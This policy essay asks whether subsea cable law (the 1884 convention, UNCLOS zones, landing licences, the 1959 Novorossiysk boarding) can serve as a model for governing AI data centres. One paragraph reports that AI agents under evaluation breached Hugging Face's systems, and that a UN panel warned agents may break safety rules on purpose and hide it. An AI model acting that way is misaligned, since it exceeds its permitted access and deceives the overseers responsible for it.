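# Subsea cable governance as a model for shared rules on AI infrastructure

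## What subsea cables and AI data centres are, and who governs them

A subsea cable is a fibre-optic cable on the seabed that carries data between countries. An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips on which companies train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Private companies own most of both, and in each case people depend on equipment governed by another country's law. States began addressing this problem for cables in the telegraph age. An 1884 convention required its parties to punish people who damaged cables, and sea law, landing licences and industry standards have developed since. AI data centres have no rules of comparable age or breadth. Cables are a reasonable place to look for a model, especially because they also carry AI services across oceans.

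### The cables and their owners

Lasers at one end of a subsea cable fire billions of times a second down glass fibres about as thick as a hair, and receivers at the other end pick up the pulses. Layers of metal and plastic protect the fibres, and in deep water the cable is as wide as a garden hose. Near the shore, owners often add steel wire and bury the cable one to three metres down, according to TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm. The cable joins the land network at a cable landing station, a secure building usually close to the coast. Submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) turns the cable's light signals into electrical ones and back.

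*How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) counts 709 cable systems as of September 2026, with 607 in service and 102 planned. A system can have several branches, so the 14 transatlantic systems make 18 crossings. Vodafone's Apollo, for example, crosses the Atlantic twice by separate paths. The count leaves out power cables, research networks and cables reserved for government use, so a state that wants a register of every cable on its seabed would need more than the public map. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* puts the total length in service at over 1.5 million kilometres, and its printed map from March 2026 shows 1,893 landing stations (TeleGeography, 2026).

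Subsea cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents. Official documents often overstate this as 99% of the world's data. ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026) gives the figure as "more than 99 per cent of data traffic worldwide", which cannot be right, since a great deal of traffic never leaves the country or continent where it starts. *Do Submarine Cables Account For Over 99% of Intercontinental Data Traffic?* (Mauldin, 2023) traced one citation of the number to statistics from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in which satellites made up 0.37% of US international capacity. The latest of those data describe 2013, and satellite operators no longer have to report. Mauldin still judges the intercontinental claim true but concedes that nobody can calculate the share precisely,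 so "nearly all" is more defensible than "99%". Satellites are little more than a backup for essential services. TeleGeography cites an estimate that a unit of data costs 2,800 times less to send by cable.

Telecom carriers used to own most cables jointly, in consortia of the companies that wanted the capacity. In the late 1990s entrepreneurs began building private cables and selling capacity on them. Both models survive, but over the past decade Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have overtaken the telecom companies as the biggest investors in new cables, according to *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (Mok, 2026). A handful of such content providers use 74% of the world's international capacity, by TeleGeography's figures. One of them will often act as the anchor tenant of a new cable and sell or swap the fibre pairs it does not need. Nearly 40 cables, worth roughly $6 billion, were due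 to enter service in 2026, and TeleGeography's *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* notes that content providers are building much of this capacity for their own use. Owners rarely lay cables themselves, and four specialist contractors make and install the great majority.

This change of ownership matters for the comparison with AI because the same four technology companies are also among the largest builders of AI data centres. A government may be discussing a cable landing with Google in one ministry and a data centre with Google in another. The overlap is incomplete, since OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not invested directly in cables, although Mok points out in CircleID's *Undersea Cables as a Layer of the AI Tech Stack* that its backers Microsoft and SoftBank have.

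### From a question to an answer

AI data centres do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips build a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Inference runs the trained model to answer requests, such as a question to a chatbot. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that inference generally needs fewer chips working in parallel and skips backpropagation, the training step that works backwards from the model's errors to correct it. Inference is usually more sensitive to delay because someone may be waiting for the reply, but a few seconds hardly matter for some inference jobs, such as reviewing a stack of documents overnight.

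Suppose a user in São Paulo puts a question to a chatbot whose chips are in Virginia. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (Luo and Yang, 2026) models such a journey as running from a client to a service node and then to a compute node. The client is the user's phone or laptop, which sends the request over the mobile network and land fibre to the service node, a group of servers that the provider typically places near its users. The service node admits the request, chooses a data centre for it and sends it overland to a landing station on the Brazilian coast. Terminal equipment there turns the signal into pulses of light, which run along a subsea cable to a landing station in the United States, where similar equipment turns them back into electrical signals. Land fibre takes the request to the data centre, the compute node, where it waits in a queue before the chips run the model.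 The answer returns the same way, or over another cable if the first is broken, and the service node streams it to the user.

Luo and Yang express the total delay as a sum:

total delay = (user to service node) + m × (service node to data centre) + (queue) + (time to run the model)

Here m is the number of times the service node has to consult the data centre to finish the job. Distance matters mainly through the second term. Light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, and São Paulo is some 7,700 kilometres from northern Virginia in a straight line, so a round trip takes at least 77 milliseconds. Real cables take longer routes. In their simulation, Luo and Yang give live assistants a budget of 100 to 300 milliseconds, ordinary questions 500 to 1,500 milliseconds, and background agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps) 5 to 60 seconds. One round trip therefore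 uses much of the tightest budget and very little of the others. Even ten round trips would delay an agent by less than a second. For most AI work, then, a data centre on another continent is close enough. The budgets are assumptions for a stylised model, but the margins are wide enough that this conclusion does not depend on the exact values.

Other factors do keep inference near its users. Moving a long conversation to a different data centre can force the new one to process the earlier text again, and cloud companies charge for data that leaves a region. Legal prohibitions also limit where inference can run. In Luo and Yang's model, they rule out a location however cheap its electricity is.

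Cross-border inference, meaning inference in one country for users in another, is common because the chips are in so few places. North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific together host over 90% of the AI computing capacity that leading firms have projected, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026). *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud chips that divided the world into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Users in a Compute Desert who want a large model must normally use one hosted abroad. Building data centres at home would not end cross-border traffic because, as Mok argues in the CircleID essay, providers would still need links between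 data centres to balance load and provide backup when one fails.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges less for access to AI models through its Bedrock service when customers let it process their requests in supported data centres worldwide. *Global cross-Region inference* puts the price at about 10% below that of the option confined to one geography. *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes the narrower option, which is meant for customers with data residency requirements and keeps requests inside, for example, the US or the EU. Under the global option, the region field used in permission checks reads "unspecified", so those checks cannot identify where a request will be processed.

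OpenAI makes separate commitments about where it stores data and where it runs the model. Under its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, eligible business and education customers can have their content stored in any of ten regions, including Australia, India and Japan. Only in Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates can they also require that the chips running the model be in the region, and even then tasks such as routing requests or extracting text from an uploaded file may happen elsewhere. A company in Australia can therefore store its chat history there but has no guarantee that the model runs there. A law that covers only where data is stored would not address where the model runs.

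### Who governs the cables

A coastal state's power over a cable shrinks with distance from its coast. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) divides the sea into zones and sets the rules for each, and the Centre for International Law's *Relevant UNCLOS Provisions* (2009) collects the articles that matter here. In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast, the coastal state is sovereign and may set conditions for any cable that enters. In the exclusive economic zone, which runs from there to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state controls resources such as fish and energy, but every other state is free to sail and lay cables. The continental shelf is the seabed beneath that zone and, in some places, beyond it. All states may lay cables there, and the coastal state may not impede them except through reasonable measures to do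 with its resources. It can require its approval for a pipeline's route across the shelf, but the paragraph that gives it this power does not cover cables. All states may also lay cables in the high seas, beyond these zones.

The zones matter in practice because more than half of cable faults happen between 12 and 200 nautical miles from a coast. Cable industry figures reported by TeleGeography place 43% of faults within 12 nautical miles and 98% within 200. Between those limits, the coastal state controls fishing and oil extraction but generally not a foreign ship whose anchor damages a cable. Power over that ship lies mainly with its flag state, the country where it is registered.

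Four kinds of authority govern subsea cables. UNCLOS settles who may lay cables where, and obliges states to make certain damage an offence. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, sets technical standards and brings governments and companies together. From 2024 to 2026 it ran an advisory body on cable resilience with the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body which cable owners dominate but governments may also join. The ICPC writes the industry's recommendations for routing, installing, protecting and repairing cables. It had 258 members in April 2026, ten of them governments, according to its *2026 Plenary Highlights* (2026). National licensing authorities, such as the FCC in the United States, grant or refuse the landing licence, a state's permission to bring a cable ashore and operate it.

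Of the four, only the licensing authority deals directly with a particular cable and can refuse it. In *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables*, Opderbeck describes the US approach to internet cables as mostly hands-off except at the landing station, an exception he traces back to the telegraph. He notes that the United States, where 96 cables land, has never joined UNCLOS. Cable governance is therefore a patchwork, and a drafter of AI rules would be borrowing particular parts of it.

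### Who governs the data centres

AI data centres have no treaty equivalent to UNCLOS, which covers subsea cables. For now, they are governed mainly by the law of the host state, the export controls of the states that supply the chips, and private contracts. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a UN mandate met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same week that the cable advisory body approved its final report.

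The host state, the country where the data centre stands, has the clearest claim because the building, its power supply and its staff are on its territory, but other states usually have claims too. The operator state, where the company that runs the data centre has its headquarters, can claim authority over its nationals wherever they act, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data held abroad. The customer state, whose people use the service, may also make a claim on their behalf, but the hardware is outside its territory.

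Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often the host and operator states differ, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value. These numbers are rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power, stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. They also expect that limited public records led them to undercount China's share. Still, the finding is awkward for governments that pay for local data centres in the name of sovereignty, since a foreign operator may be subject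 to its own government's law.

Export controls let a state decide who may buy advanced chips made under its authority, and they apply when the chips are sold or shipped. One proposal, from Richardson and colleagues, is that operators could give the US government some control over hardware already abroad by keeping records, checking what AI companies say about their computing use and enforcing rules.

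Contracts govern much of the rest. Customers can select the AWS and OpenAI options described above only where the provider offers them, so a state that wants its hospitals' requests to stay within its borders depends on a provider's willingness to sell that option. The comparison with cables is weakest here, because a cable has to come ashore in every country it serves, where the state can refuse it or attach conditions. An AI service reaches its users over cables that are already licensed and needs no landing of its own. The states that wrote the cable rules could rely on having a landing station on their own coast. Which of those rules could work for AI infrastructure, when most of the countries that depend on it have no such building?

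## How to decide whether a cable rule can be borrowed

A drafter can use cable governance in three ways, each of which needs a different amount of proof. Some cable rules already apply to AI because AI traffic runs over cables. Others could serve as models for rules on data centres. The failures of cable governance can serve as warnings.

A cable rule that already covers AI traffic can be used without showing that AI infrastructure resembles cables. A request to a chatbot abroad travels through the same undersea fibres as email and bank transfers, so the laws that protect the fibres also protect the request. In the CircleID essay, Mok reasons that cables must carry the same share of AI traffic between continents as they do of internet traffic in general. A country that relies on foreign data centres can therefore make its access to AI services more secure through ordinary cable policy, such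 as licensing another route, without first settling any question about AI.

Copying a rule takes more justification. A state might model a licence to host AI data centres on the cable landing licence, with similar conditions on ownership or repair. But landing licences have never applied to data centres, and whatever made them work for cables may be absent there.

It is easier to learn from the failures of cable governance than to borrow its rules, because a drafter can avoid a mistake without believing that data centres resemble cables. Mok lists a lack of redundancy, limited repair capacity and gaps in maritime law, and finds that concrete action has lagged behind cooperation in the G7 and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia). Lawfare's *Wired for Failure* argues that many proposed remedies, including Opderbeck's, rely too heavily on international law that states are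 unlikely to enforce, or are too modest to help much. That criticism fits only part of Opderbeck (2026), which also recommends national licensing, open-source monitoring, financial incentives and antitrust pressure. The warning about enforcement still applies to anyone drafting an AI treaty.

### A data centre on land and three cables at sea

Consider a 500-megawatt data centre that a foreign company runs in a host state. Its chips process requests from hospitals, banks and ministries in a third country, the customer state, and the traffic crosses three subsea cables. At full power for a year, the data centre would use 4.4 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than the combined annual use of a million European households.

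If the two coasts are more than 400 nautical miles apart, each cable passes through at least five stretches of sea: the host state's territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, the high seas, and then the customer state's zone and territorial sea. The coastal state's powers change at each boundary. If a ship's anchor cuts a cable 100 nautical miles off the customer state, that state has limited power over the ship, which may fly one country's flag and belong to a company in another. By contrast, if the data centre catches fire, the host state's police can enter the building and its courts have jurisdiction.

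States wrote sea law for cables because no single state had authority over the whole route. The host state has almost all of the authority over the data centre, and can inspect the building, cut its power or seize it. It might owe the operator compensation, but it needs no permission from the customer state. If it did so, the hospitals abroad would lose their AI service while all three cables went on working, and no rule on cable damage would help them. The customer state controls the landing stations at its end, but closing a cable to put pressure on the host would also disrupt its own banks and phone calls.

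### The transfer test

The transfer test consists of five questions about a particular rule, which a drafter answers once for the cable and once for the data centre. Where the answers match, the conditions that helped the rule work at sea probably exist on land too. Where they differ, the drafter has to find a substitute for the missing conditions.

| Question | Cable at sea | Data centre on land | What to supply if the answers differ |
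|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule settle the use of a space no state owns? | Yes, beyond the territorial sea | No | A reason for the host state to limit its own power |
| Do all parties lose when someone breaks it? | Usually | Yes for outages, often no for limits on AI development | Rewards or penalties |
| Is most of the harm accidental? | Yes | Yes for outages, no for misuse of AI | Investigators and deterrents |
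| Can outsiders see a breach? | They can see the break but often not the culprit | They can see the building but not the computing | Inspection or monitoring on site |
| Can the rule ignore what the infrastructure carries? | Yes | Yes for fire, power and repair, no for dangerous uses | Agreement on which uses to forbid |

It matters who owns the space a rule covers, because ownership determines what a state gives up by agreeing to the rule. Under UNCLOS, a coastal state tolerates foreign cables on its continental shelf and gains the right to lay its own on everyone else's. A host state that accepted limits on its power over a data centre would give up authority on its own soil, perhaps for the benefit of countries that host nothing in return. The freedom to lay cables therefore has no counterpart on land. Landing licences are easier to borrow, since a state issues them under its authority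 over its own coast, just as it would license a building.

Aviation suggests that shared rules can work even within sovereign territory. States own the airspace above their territory, yet they accept the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, note that when an airline breaks the rules, all member states are expected to bar it from their airspace. This threat has force because airlines need access to foreign airspace. AI companies need access to foreign customers, but their services are harder to block than an aircraft because they arrive over cables that also carry other internet traffic.

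A rule needs little enforcement if everyone loses from a breach. Most cable damage comes close to this, since a break can disrupt users in several countries and companies at both ends want it repaired. But the impact of cable cuts varies by region (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a government that orders sabotage presumably expects to gain from it. In the running example, the operator would lose revenue and the customer state would lose a service during an outage at the data centre, so both would want a rule on prompt repair. A limit on training powerful models is different, because a state that broke it might gain an advantage over those that complied.

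Nuclear history shows how much this matters. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux's view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. In his view, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. Boudreaux doubts that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what stability would mean.

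Rules that prevent accidents may not prevent attacks. A ship's captain does not want to snag a cable, so an accurate chart or a radio warning may be enough, but someone who wants to cut the cable can use the same chart to find it. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* argues for stronger deterrence but concedes that other causes of faults are more frequent than sabotage. Data centres also have accidents, such as power failures and faulty software updates. Rules on reporting and repair suit these well but are poorly suited to deliberate misuse, because a customer who uses an AI model to plan a crime will not report it.

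Some AI failures do not fit either description. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals of their own, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide it. Accident reporting depends on someone noticing the accident. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, counts aviation's incident reporting among the practices to build on, but doubts that it will be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

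Whether parties can trust one another to comply with a rule depends on how visible a breach would be. When a cable breaks, the operators at both ends lose the signal immediately, though they may not know who caused the break. Lawfare expects undersea drones to make attribution harder. A satellite can photograph a 500-megawatt data centre and the grid company can meter its power, but neither method reliably shows what the chips are computing. If the operator promised a customer state that the building would only run inference and not train models, the state would need instruments or inspectors inside to check.

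Past security agreements suggest that inspection is worthwhile. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five of them. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to it until defectors exposed the programme. Inspection does not catch everything. An Iranian opposition group, not the International Atomic Energy Agency, revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Inspection also depends on continued consent, as Russia showed when it stopped admitting American inspectors under the New START arms treaty.

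Governments that distrust each other can protect the same cable because the protection doesn't depend on what the cable carries, so they never have to agree on what people should send. A data centre computes as well as carrying data, and rules about what it computes would require that kind of agreement. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, found that effective controls have tended to focus on physical things. Efforts against nuclear proliferation focused on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, whereas US export controls on encryption failed to stop the spread of algorithms and open-source software. A rule about the building, its power supply or its repair therefore has better prospects than a rule about software, but it would also protect a building whose operator was running a harmful service inside.

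### What research on analogies has found

People have long borrowed rules from one technology for another. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, traces international regulation of technology back to the International Telegraph Union of 1865, the forerunner of today's ITU. She observes that states adopted the instruments against nuclear proliferation that they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones. She concludes that history offers lessons but no blueprints.

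The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* catalogues 55 comparisons for AI, from electricity to weapons to minds, and argues that they can steer policy without anyone noticing. It cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health ones. A majority in both groups still favored law and order. The review also gives subsea cables as a case where emphasizing a technology's physical side affects whether people think it can be regulated globally. A drafter who starts from cables will naturally look at buildings and chips, and may come to think AI is easier to govern than it is.

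Scholars have studied the nuclear comparison most closely. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early years of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The critics she cites object that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow one, that software is hard to detect, and that companies lead AI development. They add that AI changes quickly and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison still provides concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what will not work, and precedents that make ambitious proposals more credible. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" in her sample stress its limits, which she considers a useful finding.

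Her method probably makes the analogy look better than it is. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or that made no recommendations for AI, so works that rejected the comparison outright were unlikely to be included. The review also describes how scholars use the analogy but does not show that it has improved any policy.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further than Hatz's critics by proposing replacements. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of states can withhold, and even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. AI's value increases gradually, and none of its inputs is as easy to withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced ones into China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of chip controls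 because chips, like nuclear material, are countable, expensive and made by a concentrated supply chain. Those controls may still slow a rival down even if some chips are smuggled.

AI Frontiers recommends replacements that include ICAO, the ITU and UNCLOS, because they manage capabilities that many states possess. This is encouraging for the cable comparison, but the essay does not explain which part of UNCLOS would help, and the cable articles mostly concern a space that no state owns. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also groups ICAO and UNCLOS with the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, and draws one lesson from them about common standards and continuous oversight. However, ICAO and the IMO differ a good deal in their oversight. Klein and Patrick report that ICAO audits states and publishes the safety results, and that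 its members can suspend a state's vote, whereas the IMO made audits compulsory only in 2016 and has no procedure for disputes. They also point out that governments run both bodies, while private companies dominate AI.

The comparison that governments have acted on is with climate science. Klein and Patrick liked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research without prescribing policy, but thought its cycle of six to seven years far too slow for AI. The UN General Assembly set up its AI panel in August 2025 with 40 experts. The panel had a preliminary report ready for the Geneva dialogue in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face breach by September. Its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio. States kept the idea of a shared assessment but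 shortened the timetable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says the panel's success depends on keeping both its scientific independence and the trust of governments, which it has yet to prove it can do.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies of such institutions, recommends asking which functions AI needs rather than which institution it most resembles. Microsoft has an interest in the answer, because it builds both cables and data centres and might not welcome a single strong regulator. But Klein and Patrick reach a similar view independently, and the UN panel illustrates it reasonably well.

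### For and against reasoning from cables

Drafters will reason by analogy even if advised not to. Courts and ministries faced with something new use categories they already know, partly because amending a treaty is slow. An explicit comparison that states its questions is at least easier to criticize than an unspoken one. Several objections to the nuclear comparison also do not apply to cables. Private companies own most cables, their uses are mainly civilian, and governments can agree to protect them without first agreeing that a catastrophe is near. Cable governance also has a long record, including its failures.

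That record does not show why cables have worked. Balsillie Papers' *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* credits redundant connections, reciprocal routing, shared repair costs and cooperation between companies and governments, but does not list treaty law. A drafter could copy the treaty and leave out the spare cables, which may have mattered more. Nobody can observe how cables would have fared without the 1884 convention or UNCLOS, and Hatz reports the same complaint about nuclear lessons.

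Borrowed rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that locking in an inadequate central institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If a treaty on AI data centres took that long, its rules might well be written for a kind of building that was outdated by the time they applied.

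These objections apply most strongly to copying a whole institution. With a single rule, a drafter can find out who enforced it, who paid and what happened when someone broke it. For the hospitals in the customer state, the drafter may then choose a contract instead of a treaty. A contract requiring the operator to keep spare capacity in a second country would copy the redundancy that has kept cables reliable, and the customer state could ask for it without the host state's consent.

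## Making it an offence to damage a cable or a data centre

A contract can require an operator to keep spare capacity, but it cannot bind a captain who drags an anchor across a cable or a hacker who breaks into a data centre. States deal with such outsiders through criminal law. In 1884, 26 governments agreed on a common offence of damaging cables when they signed the Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables in Paris. Most of UNCLOS's provisions on cable damage come from that convention.

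### The 1884 offence

The Convention covers cables outside territorial waters that land in a member's territory. Breaking or injuring one wilfully or by culpable negligence, meaning carelessness bad enough to deserve blame, is a punishable offence. A crew that damages a cable to save their lives or their ship commits no offence if they first took every necessary precaution. Governments promised to propose laws to their legislatures that would punish offenders with a fine, imprisonment or both, but the Convention sets no minimum penalty.

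The convention's official text is in French, and the English versions differ slightly on what counts as an offence. The *Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables*, in the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's Australian treaty series, covers damage that "might interrupt or obstruct" telegraph traffic. *Protection of Submarine Cables*, the American translation in the National Security Archive, covers damage "resulting in" an interruption. A captain who gouged a cable but left it working could therefore be guilty under the Australian text but not the American one.

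Governments also had to show that they had passed the laws they had promised. A protocol of 1887 set 1 May 1888 as the date the Convention would come into force, provided that any government still without a law had passed one by then. France examined the laws and notified the other members of them, and a country that wanted to join later had to submit its own. The deadline seems to have prompted at least the United States to act, since Congress passed its law on 29 February 1888. The next day Secretary of State Bayard sent the text to Paris for the French government in *Mr. Bayard to Mr. McLane*.

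Article VII covers ships whose anchor or net has caught on a cable. Hauling it up may break the cable, and cutting it loose means losing it. The cable's owner must compensate a shipowner who can prove they sacrificed an anchor, net or other fishing gear to spare the cable. The crew should write a statement straight away if they can, and the captain must make a declaration to the authorities within 24 hours of reaching port.

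Evidence is hard to get at sea because the only witnesses are usually the suspect's own crew. Article X therefore lets a warship's officers demand proof of nationality from a merchant or fishing vessel they suspect. They may also write a report for use in court, to which the accused can add an explanation in their own language. The flag state's courts try the case. If those courts cannot act, each member may try its own nationals. Enforcement therefore depends on whether the suspect ship's government wants to act, as the International Institute of Communications' *Safeguarding the Physical ICT Layer* points out.

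The Convention's protection lapses in wartime, because Article XV leaves belligerents free to act. When Britain signed, it declared that in a war it would treat cables "as if the Convention did not exist". The law of armed conflict might protect them instead, but that is a separate question.

### The boarding of the *Novorossiysk*

The warship power has one well-documented use. In late February 1959, five transatlantic cables broke off Newfoundland. AT&T, the American telephone company that maintained the cables, sent an aircraft, which found the Soviet trawler *Novorossiysk* nearby and dropped a note telling its crew to stop trawling there.

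*Tough Break*, by the historian Timothy Sayle, uses newly released Canadian files to describe what followed. The CIA alerted Ottawa and London because the three governments had agreed to treat disruption of the cables as a sign that war might be near. The same day, the US Navy ordered the destroyer *Roy O. Hale* to stop and board the trawler, relying on the 1884 Convention, which both the United States and Russia had signed. Canada's government was alarmed, and its ambassador told the State Department that boarding would be "inappropriate and unwise". When Washington refused to back down, Prime Minister Diefenbaker kept Canadian destroyers away.

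*The 1884 International Convention for Protection of Submarine Cables* (Burnett, 2011) describes the unarmed boarding party's 70 minutes on the trawler. The ship's papers were in order. According to its logs, the trawler was over the cables at about the time of each break. Its gear could reach them, it had caught fish that live on the seabed, and some of its trawling wire had snapped under strain. All of this fitted a fishing accident, and Sayle reports that the captain was friendly and cooperative. The party went well beyond the text of Article X, which mentions nationality papers and a report but not inspection of the catch or gear.

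The Soviet Union called the accusation a fabrication. According to TIME's *Strong Presumption*, the United States replied that the evidence pointed strongly to the trawler. But the Convention reserved the trial for Soviet courts, so the United States could not prosecute even with good evidence. The boarding also did diplomatic damage, even though the captain cooperated and the CIA soon decided that no attack was coming. Writing in 2011, Burnett knew of no other recorded use of the Convention's boarding power, though some press reports counted Denmark's pursuit of a Chinese ship in the Baltic in 2024 as a second.

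### What UNCLOS kept and what it left out

UNCLOS (United Nations, 1982) establishes the freedom to lay cables in Article 87 for the high seas, Article 112 for the deep seabed and Article 79 for the continental shelf. On the high seas, states must exercise this freedom with due regard for one another's interests. Articles 113 to 115 keep some of the 1884 rules on damage but omit those that helped a navy or a repair ship at the scene.

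| Rule | 1884 Convention | UNCLOS |
|---|---|---|
| Punish wilful or negligent damage | Articles II and XII | Article 113 |
| Make a cable owner pay for breaking another cable while laying or repairing its own | Article IV | Article 114 |
| Compensate a ship that sacrifices its gear | Article VII | Article 115 |
| Keep one nautical mile from a ship repairing a cable | Article V | None |
| Keep a quarter of a mile from a buoy marking a cable under repair | Article VI | None |
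| Let warships check a suspect's papers and report | Article X | None |
| Leave belligerents free to act | Article XV | None |

Unlike the earlier provision it is based on, Article 113 also covers conduct "calculated or likely" to break a cable, so a state should be able to punish a captain who drags an anchor towards a cable even if the anchor misses.

The omitted articles still bind states that belong to both treaties, because UNCLOS leaves compatible older agreements in place. Burnett counts 41 members of the 1884 Convention, including only Australia and Japan from their region, while about 170 parties have joined UNCLOS. Under UNCLOS alone, a warship outside the territorial sea may board a foreign merchant ship only in a few cases, such as when it suspects piracy or has the flag state's consent.

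The one-mile rule in Article V shows that a precise provision can be enforced when one country controls the whole case. French fishermen once surrounded cable repair ships with nets and demanded money to let them work. In 2009 a court in Boulogne ordered eleven of them to pay damages under the French rules that implement Article V. The international collision regulations apply far more widely, but they only require other vessels to keep out of a repair ship's way. Burnett would add the one-mile distance to them because a radar operator can measure it.

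UNCLOS also does not expressly prohibit states from deliberately damaging cables, as Davenport notes in a paper for the Hoover Institution. Article 113 requires states to punish ships and people. The International Law Association (ILA), a worldwide society of international lawyers, therefore treats a state's own responsibility separately from the prosecution of offenders in its *Third Report on Intentional Damage to Submarine Cables and Pipelines* (2024).

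### One ship, one cable and three states

Suppose again that a ship's anchor cuts one of the hospitals' cables 100 nautical miles off the customer state. The ship flies the flag of a second country, and its captain is a citizen of a third.

The customer state has suffered the harm, and its cable company soon knows roughly where and when the cable broke. The state's navy can follow the ship but needs the flag state's consent to board. The customer state has probably passed the law that Article 113 requires, but that law need only cover its own ships and people under its jurisdiction. Article 113 does not give a coastal state criminal jurisdiction over cable damage in its exclusive economic zone, although the International Institute of Communications describes UNCLOS as doing so. A drafter who relied on that description would overestimate what a coastguard may do.

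The flag state can order the ship into port and prosecute, but it has little incentive to do so because the damage did not disrupt its own services, and it may never have passed the offence into law. The captain's state can try him when he comes home, if its law includes the offence and someone sends it the evidence. If all three states were parties to the 1884 Convention, the customer state's navy could at least check the ship's papers and write a report, but the report would still go to the flag state's prosecutors. The captain could go unpunished even if all three governments met their obligations.

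A coastal state can tighten its own law without closing this gap. Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Singapore have created cable protection zones where they restrict fishing, dredging or anchoring. Opderbeck concludes that, beyond the territorial sea, a state can enforce such a zone only against ships flying its own flag. To close the gap, neighbouring states would have to agree to enforce one another's zones, and the countries that register much of the world's shipping would have to join them. Waiting for the ship to enter port may not work either, since a Finnish court dismissed a case of that kind in 2025.

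### How many states have passed the law, and what they threaten

There seems to be no complete count of the states that have implemented Article 113. The closest is the ILA's *Table of National Legislation on Submarine Cables and Pipelines* (2022), which is labelled a work in progress. A state's inclusion in the table doesn't prove that it has created the offence. For example, the provision listed for Antigua and Barbuda recognises the freedom to lay cables in its exclusive economic zone but creates no offence.

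UNCLOS Debate's *Protection of underseas cables in Article 113 in UNCLOS is insufficient* reports that many members have not extended their criminal law as the article requires, and that many of the rest rely on statutes from the era of the 1884 Convention, which usually impose fines. David Hunt (2025), an arbitration lawyer, makes a similar complaint. Neither gives a figure, so a drafter cannot responsibly be more exact than "many".

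The old statutes vary in severity. Britain's law, which survives in the Irish Statute Book's *Submarine Telegraph Act, 1885*, originally set a maximum of five years' penal servitude for wilful damage, but only three months in prison and a £100 fine for negligence. The American act of 1888 allowed up to two years and $5,000 for wilful damage, and three months and $500 for negligence. Those limits were still in the US Code more than 130 years later. Burnett puts the average repair at $1 million to $3 million or more, so the highest American fine would cover at most half of one per cent of the bill. Australia has moved furthest from these limits, with up to ten years in prison for damaging a cable in one of its protection zones.

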